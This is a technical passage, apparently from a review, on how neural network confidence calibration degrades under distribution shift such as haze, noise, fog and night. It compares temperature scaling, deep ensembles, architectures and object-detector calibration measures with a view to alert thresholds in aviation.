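| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| contrast halved | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| noise 1.5 times larger | 1 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 2.25 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| both of these | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| noise cut by a fifth | 1 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| contrast and noise halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| contrast × 0.64, noise × 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

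If the team knew that contrast had halved, it could set $T = 2$ and the network would correctly output 0.75 instead of 0.9, but the AUC would still be 0.76. Discrimination in this model depends on $a/b$ and calibration on $a/b^2$, so a shift can damage either one without the other.

Adding hazy frames to the validation set only partly fixes the problem. On an even mix of normal and half-contrast frames, the fitted temperature lies between 1 and 2, which leaves the clear frames underconfident and the hazy ones overconfident. A temperature fitted only to clean data does not account for haze. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of models for geospatial imagery, gives an example in which a temperature fitted this way left the ECE under heavy cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 without scaling.

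### Shifts that cause underconfidence

The network is underconfident when the slope exceeds 1, which happens whenever $a$ is greater than $b^2$. A quieter sensor can cause this, as the case with a fifth less noise shows. So can halving contrast and noise together, although the images may look worse to a person. Halving every value of $x$ halves every reported log-odds, but the two kinds of frame remain as easy to tell apart as before. A low-confidence alert set at 0.95 would then sound on frames scored at 0.9, even though the network is right on 99% of them.

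Temperature scaling can make calibration worse under shift if the network starts out underconfident. Suppose its slope is 1.25 on clean validation images. The fitted temperature is then 0.8, which raises the network's confidence. If bad weather multiplies the slope by 0.8, the raw scores happen to become calibrated, while the scaled scores have a slope of 0.8 and are overconfident.

Hekler and colleagues observed a similar reversal. The raw ECE of the newer ImageNet networks fell as the images became more corrupted, which they attribute to growing overconfidence cancelling the initial underconfidence. For EVA, temperature scaling made the ECE worse at the two most severe levels of corruption. The cancellation may not carry over to aviation. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, the ECE rose with corruption as usual, and a team adapting a general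 image network to runway detection would retrain it in much the same way.

### An offset that no temperature can repair

Some shifts add a constant to the feature. If haze lowers every value of $x$ by 0.5 and $m = 1$, the means become 0.5 and −1.5, and the true log-odds are $2(x + 0.5) = z + 1$. The network now understates the probability of traffic on every frame:

| Reported probability of traffic | True probability | $T$ needed to correct it |
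|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The frame scored 0.1 needs a temperature above 1, and the frame scored 0.9 needs one below 1. At 0.5 the log-odds are zero, so dividing them by any temperature leaves the score unchanged. The error at 0.1 would matter most under the rule that weights misses nine to one, because the alert threshold there is 0.1. Frames scored just below it get no alert despite a real probability of over 20%.

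A change in the hazard's frequency has the same form. In the earlier example, the share of frames containing traffic fell from half to 1%, which subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds of traffic in every frame.

Guo and colleagues derived temperature scaling from Platt scaling, an older method that multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds a second. Given labelled frames from the new conditions, Platt scaling could correct both the slope and the offset here. It is not enough if haze makes $x$ noisier in frames with traffic than in frames without, because the true log-odds then contain an $x^2$ term.

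### The same slope in graph networks

*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) derives a matching formula for graph neural networks. These networks classify linked items, such as the accounts in a payment network, by averaging each item's features with those of its neighbours. If the logits have mean $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with variance $s^2$, the calibration slope is $2\mu/s^2$. In the one-feature model, $\mu = 2am^2$ and $s^2 = 4m^2b^2$ after the shift, so the slope is again $a/b^2$.

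In a graph, the pattern of links can also shift. Suppose 80% of links join items of the same class in development, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. Bahi's formula gives a slope of 1.61 if that share rises to 90%, and 0.28 if it falls to 60%, because averaging over neighbours then blurs the classes together. In simulations, the temperatures predicted from the formula differed from the best ones by 0.11 on average.

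Bahi also tested five real graphs with noise added to the features. A single temperature fitted on labels from the shifted data brought the ECE to 0.024 or less on all five. A single temperature can therefore be enough when labels from the new conditions are available and the shift affects every item in the same way. An aircraft that flies in and out of haze during one approach has no labels for the new conditions, and the haze does not affect every image in the same way.

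Bahi concludes that covariate shift always causes overconfidence, but uses the term to mean added feature noise, which corresponds to $b$ above 1 with $a$ unchanged. Halving both contrast and noise, as in the table, also changes the inputs, but it causes underconfidence. Bahi's derivation also assumes a classifier with no constant term and classes placed symmetrically around zero, so nothing in it corresponds to the offset.

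### When calibration survives a shift

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give an exact condition for a change of inputs to leave calibration as it was. They assume that the true probability of a hazard given the full image, $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, stays the same and only the mix of images changes. Calibration at a score $s$ is then unchanged if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[P(Y=1 \mid X) \mid S=s\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[P(Y=1 \mid X) \mid S=s\bigr].$$

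In words, the images that receive score $s$ in service must contain hazards at the same average rate as the images that received it in development, but they don't have to be the same kind of image. The same condition applies to top-class confidence, with accuracy in place of the hazard rate. In the earlier example of clear and hazy frames scored at 0.8, a larger share of hazy frames broke calibration because the network was right more often on the clear ones. If it had been right on 80% of each, calibration at that score would have held for any mix of the two.

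Dong and colleagues construct a case in which the inputs shift from a normal distribution centred on −0.5 to one centred on +0.5. Both the score and the true probability depend only on the distance from zero, so the inputs +1 and −1 have the same score, 0.75, and the same true probability, 0.5. After the shift, more inputs lie near +1 and fewer near −1, but the average true probability at that score is still 0.5. The classifier is overconfident by 0.25 at that score both before and after the shift, so the condition preserves existing errors as well as good calibration.

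The condition is hard to check in service because $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ is unknown for the new images. Dong and colleagues estimate it with an extra output layer trained on development labels, but that estimate could be wrong in conditions the labels don't cover.

A shift can reduce safety even if it preserves calibration. When contrast falls to 0.64 of its old value and noise to 0.8, the slope in the one-feature model is still 1, and a score of 0.9 still means a 90% chance of traffic. But the AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.87, and a smaller share of frames with traffic reach 0.9.

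## Deep ensembles, and how the methods compare on corrupted images

A deep ensemble consists of several networks and lowers its confidence on frames where they disagree, whereas temperature scaling applies the same correction to every frame, clear or hazy. In a large comparison from 2019, ensembles stayed better calibrated than temperature scaling on most corrupted photographs, although their calibration got worse too. Researchers have since found single networks that also stay well calibrated on corrupted images, and some doubt that disagreement explains much of the ensembles' benefit.

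### Averaging several networks

To build an ensemble, a team trains the same network design several times on the same data. Each run starts from different random weights, so the finished networks differ. In service every member processes the frame, and the system averages their softmax probabilities:

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}$$

Here $M$ is the number of members and $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. The ensemble's confidence is the largest $\bar{p}_k$.

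Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two classes it is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit when both have probability 0.5. The entropy of the averaged output splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k}\log_2\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar{p}_k}$$

The first part is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, a measure of how uncertain those predictions are. The second part is the disagreement among members, which is zero only if they all output the same probabilities.

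Suppose three members report the following probabilities of traffic on three frames, all of which do contain traffic:

| Frame | Members | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.94, 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| C | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

On frame A, each member has a confidence of at least 0.94 in its own answer, but the ensemble's confidence is 0.65. A low-confidence alert set at 0.9 would sound for the ensemble but not for any member alone. Averaging also helps an alert based on the hazard score. If the aircraft carried only the third network, the hazard score would be 0.04, below an alert threshold of 0.1, and the system would miss the traffic.

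Frame B has the same average, but all of its entropy is uncertainty that the members share. The traffic might be too small in the image to identify, in which case adding members would not help.

On frame C, all three members are confidently wrong. Their average score of 0.03 is too low to trigger the hazard-score alert, and the ensemble's confidence of 0.97 is too high to trigger the low-confidence alert. Disagreement among the members is almost zero, so a monitor based on disagreement would not flag the frame either.

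### Why the members can share an error

The ensemble members share the same training images and architecture. If traffic in those images is nearly always a sharp, dark shape against a bright sky, every member is likely to learn that cue, whatever its starting weights. Haze then removes the cue for all members at once.

In an extreme case of the one-feature model, every ensemble member computes the same contrast $x$ and therefore outputs the same log-odds. When haze halves the contrast, each member outputs 0.9 where the true probability is 0.75, and averaging three members still gives 0.9.

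Training an ensemble's members differently can make shared errors less likely. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) paired a standard network with a robust one, trained to ignore cues that may not hold elsewhere. They calibrated each network on data like its training data, then averaged the two networks' outputs. Across 11 natural shifts, such as a change of region, accuracy on the shifted data was 65.2% for the standard networks, 72.3% for the robust ones and 74.5% for the pairs.

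The pairs did well when a misleading cue disappeared from the new data. When the cue reversed and pointed to the wrong class, a pair's accuracy was between those of its two members. These results also measure accuracy, not calibration. Kumar and colleagues note that members calibrated on familiar data are usually very miscalibrated on shifted data.

An overconfident member can also outweigh the others. If two members give traffic a probability of 0.6 and a third gives it 0.01, the average is 0.40, and the ensemble predicts "no traffic" although two of its three members favor traffic. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) describes this effect, but calibrating the members first made little difference in its experiments, perhaps because the members had been only slightly underconfident.

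### Underconfidence on familiar images

Averaging never raises confidence above the members' mean confidence. For any frame,

$$\max_k \bar{p}_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k},$$

and the two sides are equal only if the members share a top class. On frame A the left side is 0.65 and the right side is 0.96.

Accuracy, by contrast, usually rises, because some of the members' random errors cancel. Suppose each member is calibrated and correct on 80% of frames, so its mean confidence is 0.80. The ensemble's mean confidence is then at most 0.80, so if the ensemble is correct on 85% of frames, it is underconfident by at least 5 percentage points.

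An ensemble can be underconfident even on frames where its members agree. Suppose traffic is present in half of all frames, and two calibrated members both output a probability of 0.8 for traffic, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent given the true class, the combined odds are 16 to 1 by Bayes' theorem, a probability of 0.94, but the ensemble's average is still 0.8. If both members rely on the same evidence, 0.8 is correct. For members trained on the same images, the correct probability is probably somewhere in between.

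*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) shows that calibrated members do not guarantee a calibrated ensemble, and confirms the underconfidence on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports that its ensembles for predicting El Niño events were still well calibrated, but had a higher ECE than almost all of their members.

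*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that averaging the members' predictions consistently lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the members are overconfident and typically worsens it if they are calibrated or underconfident. Corrupted images often make networks overconfident, so an ensemble that is slightly underconfident on clean images has some margin before it becomes overconfident.

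A team can remove the underconfidence by fitting a temperature to the whole ensemble. The fitted value will often be below 1, which raises confidence on every frame, including hazy ones, and reduces that margin. The order of scaling and averaging also matters, because scaling the members' logits first can change the class the ensemble picks, even though each member's top class stays the same (*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, 2025).

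### The 2019 comparison

Later studies usually start from the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, who trained a 50-layer residual network (ResNet) on ImageNet and a 20-layer one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then tested each network on 80 corrupted versions of its test set, covering 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each.

The temperatures came from clean validation images, and each ensemble had ten members. The study also included dropout, which here meant running a single network 128 times with random parts switched off each time and averaging the outputs. The task in the third dataset was to predict whether a user would click on an online advertisement.

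The table gives each method's median ECE over the corrupted versions, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions reached or exceeded.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
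| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling helped on both sets of photographs, but less on the harder corruptions. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median by 61% and the upper quartile by only 38%. The ensemble cut the median by 71% and the upper quartile by 62%.

Ensembles also lose calibration, but more slowly. Their ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.031 at the lower quartile to 0.110 at the upper quartile, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 11 percentage points on a quarter of the corrupted versions. Temperature scaling's ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.180 between the same quartiles. Ensembles were therefore less well calibrated than temperature scaling on the mildest corruptions, which fits the underconfidence that averaging produces on familiar images.

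The results were different on advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing some of the categories that describe each case with random ones. A temperature fitted on unshifted data gave worse calibration than plain softmax, and the ensemble's median ECE was no better than that of plain softmax. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, 0.366 compared with 0.385, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The ensemble's advantage in calibration on photographs may not carry over to other kinds of input, such as radar tracks or engine data.

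A test on bacterial DNA is more relevant to a fixed threshold. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mix of those and 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best, but even they were correct on fewer than 65% of the outputs with a confidence of at least 0.9. Any output for an unfamiliar class counts as wrong, so this figure depends on how many inputs from unfamiliar classes the test contains.

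Ten networks also need ten times the computing and storage of one. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, with small further gains up to 50.

### Architecture and size

The 2019 study tested modest convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 trained models from 16 families on clean ImageNet photographs and on corrupted ones at five severities. ECE generally rose with severity, but more slowly for the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer families, which don't use convolutions. For some recent families it rose so slowly that, according to the paper, the loss of accuracy is the bigger practical concern.

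Within most model families, the larger models had slightly higher ECE on clean photographs but lower ECE on heavily corrupted ones, especially after temperature scaling. A team that picks the model with the best calibration on clear-weather frames could therefore reject one that would be better calibrated in fog.

More pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. One ResNet design had an ECE of 0.0185 on clean images whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

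Ovadia and colleagues compared correction methods on the same few networks and found that good calibration on clean data usually did not predict good calibration on shifted data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* instead compared architectures, and those with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combination on other sets of photographs. Both findings can hold because a temperature fitted on clean images removes an error specific to those images, while an architecture may extract features that survive corruption.

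For low-confidence alerts, accuracy can matter more than a small difference in calibration. The study compared two networks that could abstain for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than the other's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. It had the lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

The choice of bins can reverse a comparison based on ECE alone. In one family of models, more accurate networks had lower ECE with one set of bins and higher ECE with another. The choice of bins rarely affected which models had the best combination of accuracy and calibration.

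### Large pretrained models

Hekler and colleagues later found that developers' choice of starting network affected whether confidence was too high or too low under distribution shift. Newer ImageNet networks largely remained underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, did so even under severe shift, both on simulated corruptions and on real changes in the data. Older networks moved much further towards overconfidence.

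*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a similar contrast for CLIP and SigLIP, two models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. Both models are underconfident because their raw similarity scores give all classes nearly equal probabilities. Networks trained for the specific task instead become somewhat overconfident under shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. The results may differ because these models' confidence depends on how their developers scale the similarity scores before the softmax.

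Large pretrained models can still fail badly on corrupted images. *Beyond Accuracy* added simulated cloud to satellite images and tested small classifiers, called probes, built on top of a pretrained network. Ensembles of probes improved calibration under heavy cloud, but the calibration error remained large. The probes share most of their processing, which may limit how much their predictions can differ. A probe based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

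Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, in simulated low light. The model had to pick the right name for a photographed dish from four options. On the darkest images, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its confidence, measured as the average probability of the words it produced, dropped by only 0.06.

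The AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers also fell, from 0.92 to 0.62, with an uncertainty range that included chance. Ferdous also asked the model to state its confidence as a number, and the average stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. A temperature of 0.5, fitted on clean images, worsened the ECE of this stated confidence in the darkest images from 0.65 to 0.76, because it raised values that were already far too high. The study has one author and about 100 images per condition, but a 77-point drop in accuracy is far too large to be chance. The accuracy of a second model, SmolVLM, fell from 97% to 42% on the same test.

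### Severity by severity on CIFAR-100-C

CIFAR-100-C applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-100 test photographs at five severities. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, report the ECE of a Vision Transformer at each severity, with every correction fitted on clean images only:

| Severity | Average, plain softmax | Average, temperature scaling | Fog, plain softmax | Gaussian noise, plain softmax |
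|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.108 | 0.094 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.110 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.168 | 0.129 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 0.226 | 0.199 | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.293 | 0.331 | 0.555 |

Temperature scaling removed only 11 to 13% of the calibration error, both on clean images and at every corruption severity. This is a poor result by the standards of the 2019 study, and part of the shortfall was already present on clean images, where an ECE of 0.094 remained after scaling. This network was also far worse calibrated than the Vision Transformers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, so a team can't rely on architecture alone for good calibration.

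The averages hide large differences between corruptions. The mildest noise caused a larger error than fog at severity 4. At severity 5, ECE was 0.170 for a change in brightness and 0.497 for a loss of contrast. An error budget based on the average would be far too low for a noisy sensor.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a correction that varies with a prediction's confidence rank. Its average ECE was much lower than that of temperature scaling, but still nearly tripled from 0.034 at severity 1 to 0.099 at severity 5. Their comparison does not include ensembles.

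### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) make the main criticism of ensembles in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They accept that ensembles improve accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness, but argue that a single larger network can match these improvements.

The paper gives two reasons. First, on data unlike the training set, disagreement between ensemble members, by any measure tested, did not meaningfully improve the uncertainty estimates. The images on which an ensemble improved were largely those on which a larger single network also improved. Second, an ensemble's performance on shifted data was about what its performance on familiar data would predict, so it had no special robustness to shift.

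Ovadia and colleagues had tested a version of this idea and reached the opposite conclusion. They doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network and found no better calibration at medium and high levels of corruption. But the wider network was also no more accurate at those levels, while the ensemble was, so the test differs from Abe and colleagues' comparison of an ensemble with a single network of similar accuracy. The finding that larger models keep their calibration better on corrupted images also supports the critics.

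For a team with a fixed computing budget, an ensemble of five small networks is therefore not clearly better than one large network, and the team should test both on shifted data. This criticism applies less to ensembles whose members differ by design. Kumar and colleagues designed their method to combine a standard network with a robust one, and as a check they also averaged pairs of the same kind. Using a second camera type or a separately collected training set might also make shared errors less likely, though neither study tested that.

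### From synthetic corruption to real weather

Most of these results come from clean photographs altered by software. The correct label is known, the same image can appear at every severity, and only one factor changes at a time, so an increase in ECE must come from the corruption. No one can record the same landing approach in clear air and in five densities of fog with everything else equal.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested networks trained to label every pixel of street scenes, comparing their performance on synthetic corruptions at severity 3 with their performance on real images of fog, snow and night driving. Performance on the two sets of images correlated very strongly across networks, and the paper concludes that developers do not need to collect real images of such shifts.

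That conclusion is too strong for setting a threshold. The study measured how well the networks labelled pixels, not their calibration. A strong correlation also shows only that networks that do better on one test tend to do better on the other. If every network scored 20 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog, the correlation would still be perfect. Synthetic tests can therefore help a team choose between networks, but they cannot show the miss rate at a score of 0.1 in real fog.

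Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but a fog filter applied to a flat photograph has no distance information. Real fog may also come with wet surfaces, runway lights and less traffic, so several kinds of shift occur together. Severity 3 does not correspond to any visibility in metres, so a team cannot match it to the limits of an operational design domain.

The summary statistics also don't show how the methods would perform in operation. The 2019 study weights its 80 corrupted versions equally, whether or not an aircraft camera would ever produce them, so an upper quartile over corruptions doesn't correspond to a quarter of flying hours. An airline that meets haze on 5% of approaches and heavy sensor noise on almost none would need to weight the results by those frequencies, and it would need measurements from real haze to do so.

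## Object detectors under changed weather, lighting and cameras

An airborne camera system has to locate traffic or a runway in the image, so it normally uses an object detector, which draws boxes and gives each one a class and a confidence score. The comparisons of ensembles and temperature scaling mostly used classifiers, which return one answer for every image. A detector can miss an object entirely, and the usual calibration measures leave missed objects out. In several studies, a detector's calibration error was lower on foggy, dark or corrupted images, even though its detections were worse.

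### When a box counts as correct

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true box. It is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) counts a prediction as correct if its class is right and its IoU reaches a set limit, often 0.5 in practice. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) uses the same formula as ECE, but replaces frames with reported boxes and accuracy with precision, the share of those boxes that are correct. An aircraft that the detector never boxes gets no confidence score, so it falls into no bin and adds nothing to the D-ECE.

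The overlap limit penalizes position errors more heavily on small objects. If an aircraft fills 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box has the right size but sits 4 pixels too far left, the boxes share 60 pixels and together cover 140, so the IoU is 0.43. At a limit of 0.5, this counts as a false box and a missed aircraft, although the detector has found the traffic. The same 4-pixel error on an aircraft 100 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.92. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) describes this problem for people in infrared images from drones, and replaces overlap with a measure that does not depend on object size. For an alert about distant traffic, a low overlap limit is usually more sensible than 0.5, because the crew need to know that an aircraft is there more than they need its exact outline.

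Calibration can also vary with the size and position of the box. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) added bins for both to D-ECE. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), the detectors FCOS and RetinaNet had similar calibration errors on small objects, but FCOS was better calibrated on medium-sized ones, even though the two were equally accurate there. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in new conditions, a shift can cause overconfidence or underconfidence, and the error can differ by class, object size and image region. A D-ECE computed mostly from large, nearby objects could therefore misrepresent calibration on distant traffic.

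### Localisation-aware calibration error

Two detectors can have the same precision while one draws much tighter boxes. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, introduced the localisation-aware ECE (LaECE) to take this into account:

$$\text{LaECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|D_j^c|}{|D^c|}\,\bigl|\text{conf}^c(j) - \text{prec}^c(j)\times\overline{\text{IoU}}^c(j)\bigr|$$

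$D^c$ is the set of reported boxes for class $c$, $D_j^c$ is the subset in confidence bin $j$, and $\overline{\text{IoU}}$ is the average overlap of the correct boxes in that bin. Suppose a bin has a mean confidence of 0.80, 80% of its boxes are correct, and the correct boxes have an average IoU of 0.75. The D-ECE gap is zero, but the LaECE target is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so the LaECE gap is 0.20. Averaging over classes keeps a common class, such as cars, from outweighing a rare one.

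*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) removed the overlap limit from LaECE. The resulting measure, LaECE₀, compares confidence with the average IoU of all boxes in the bin, counting a box that touches no object as zero. Under LaECE₀, a box on a real car with an IoU of 0.48 should have a confidence of 0.48, whereas LaECE with a limit of 0.5 treats it as a false box that should have a confidence of zero.

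These measures suit a planner that needs accurate positions, but they change what a score means. The cost rule for alerts requires the probability that a hazard is present, whereas a detector calibrated for LaECE₀ would give 0.48 to a loose box around an aircraft even if the aircraft was certainly there. Kuzucu and colleagues' results show that a team has to choose between calibrating for LaECE and calibrating for D-ECE. When they fitted Platt scaling to a detector for D-ECE on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, D-ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.009 but LaECE rose from 0.132 to 0.163. D-ECE with a low overlap limit is closer to what a hazard alert needs.

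### How the score floor changes the result

Most detectors return far more boxes than there are objects, so an evaluation needs a score floor, the lowest score at which a box counts. Images in the COCO validation set contain 7.3 objects on average, and Oksuz and colleagues found that one common detector, ATSS, returned 86.4 boxes per image. Nearly all the surplus boxes have low scores.

Counting low-scoring boxes can make a detector's calibration look better. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes with scores above 0.3, and the gap between their confidence and precision is 0.20. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is then 0.20. If the evaluation also counts 900 boxes with scores near 0.01, and 1% of those are correct, the added boxes have no gap and the D-ECE drops to 0.02, even though the scores near an alert threshold of 0.5 are as wrong as before.

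Oksuz and colleagues showed the effect by adding one-pixel dummy boxes with a score of zero. LaECE fell as they added more boxes, while average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors, didn't change. The choice of floor can also change which detector looks best. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors across a range of floors, and RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at the usual floor of 0.30 but the best at 0.70.

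The processing that removes duplicate and background boxes can also change calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that Faster R-CNN's object scores were underconfident before this processing and overconfident after it. A team therefore has to measure calibration on the final boxes, at the threshold it intends to use. The review also recommends measures that include background predictions, because the usual calibration plots cover only reported boxes.

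### From clear days to fog, rain, snow and night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a driving dataset. They then tested the detectors, without adjusting them, on 490 fog, 1,661 rain, 496 snow and 487 night images from ACDC, a separate driving dataset. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, which predicts all boxes in one pass. The other two were Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer.

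Their accuracy measure is mAP50, the area under the precision-recall curve at an overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over the car, bus, truck and person classes. Recall is the share of real objects found. The table gives the ECE in each condition and the relative loss of mAP50 at night.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | mAP50, clear | mAP50 lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
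| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.60 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.67 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.68 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 0.56 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 0.28 | 63% |

All three YOLO models had a lower ECE at night and in every kind of bad weather than on clear days, but they lost more than half of their accuracy at night. YOLOv8n found 49% of buses in clear daylight and only 9% (5 of 57) at night, while its ECE fell from 0.016 to 0.014. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO models have the more reliable confidence. That conclusion is a doubtful guide to setting a threshold, because the ECE does not count the 52 buses the model missed.

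The difference in ECE between the YOLO models and DETR may come partly from the minimum score a box needed to be counted, which the paper does not state. If DETR's error at night is overconfidence, its ECE of 0.579 implies that the counted boxes had a mean score of at least 0.579, because confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the confidence itself. A standard DETR returns 100 candidate boxes per image, and the night images contain about six labelled objects each, so counting every candidate would probably have given a far lower mean. The DETR figure therefore seems to cover mainly high-scoring boxes. Evaluations of YOLO models often use a minimum as low as 0.001, which would add many boxes with near-zero confidence and precision and pull the ECE towards zero. If the minimums did differ in this way, the table is weak evidence about which architecture has better-calibrated scores.

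DETR's training is another possible cause. All five detectors trained for the same number of passes over the data at the same learning rate, but DETR's mAP50 in clear weather was only 0.28, less than half that of YOLO11m. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained a related detector, Deformable DETR, for four times as long on larger images of street scenes, its D-ECE fell from 0.138 to 0.029.

Comparing conditions for a single detector is safer, but even then ECE doesn't follow accuracy. Faster R-CNN's ECE was highest in rain, where it lost 19% of its mAP50, and lower at night, where it lost 50%. Its precision and recall are more informative. At night, its recall on cars fell from 81% to 69% and its precision from 48% to 18%, so false boxes increased more than misses. Mahin and colleagues report a different pattern for YOLOv8n, whose recall on cars fell from 70% to 52% and precision from 82% to 62%.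 The two detectors would therefore need different changes to an alert threshold.

In fog, four of the five detectors lost almost no mAP50, and DETR lost 3%. But the fog set contains only 23 buses, and the results are not broken down by visibility, so they are not enough to judge performance at any particular density of fog. The two datasets also come from different roads and cameras, which may account for part of the losses in the other conditions. A clear-weather test on the ACDC roads would separate the effect of the roads and cameras from that of the conditions.

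### A better ECE from a model that labels almost nothing

Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*. They tested a YOLO model that a search-and-rescue robot uses to label the pixels in a scene as, for example, grass or wood. Like a detector that draws boxes, it can leave part of an image unlabelled. They tested it on 52 simulated images of a disaster arena and 72 photographs of the real arena.

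| | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy on scored pixels | 54.0% | 98.5% |
| Share of all pixels labelled | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The third row shows that the model left 99% of the real pixels unlabelled. The few it did label were easy ones, with confidence close to 1 and nearly always correct, so confidence matched accuracy. This is why the first two rows alone make the model look much better in reality than in simulation. The score floor was already 0.001, so lowering a threshold from, say, 0.5 to 0.1 could not have recovered the missing pixels.

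The scoring may explain part of the poor result in simulation. The model's most common label, S100, has no counterpart among the terrain types that Argüello Ron and colleagues scored, and they did not count it as correct. S100 covered 5.2% of all pixels in simulation and 0.5% in the real images, so mismatched labels could account for some of the change in ECE. They do not affect the fall in the share of labelled pixels.

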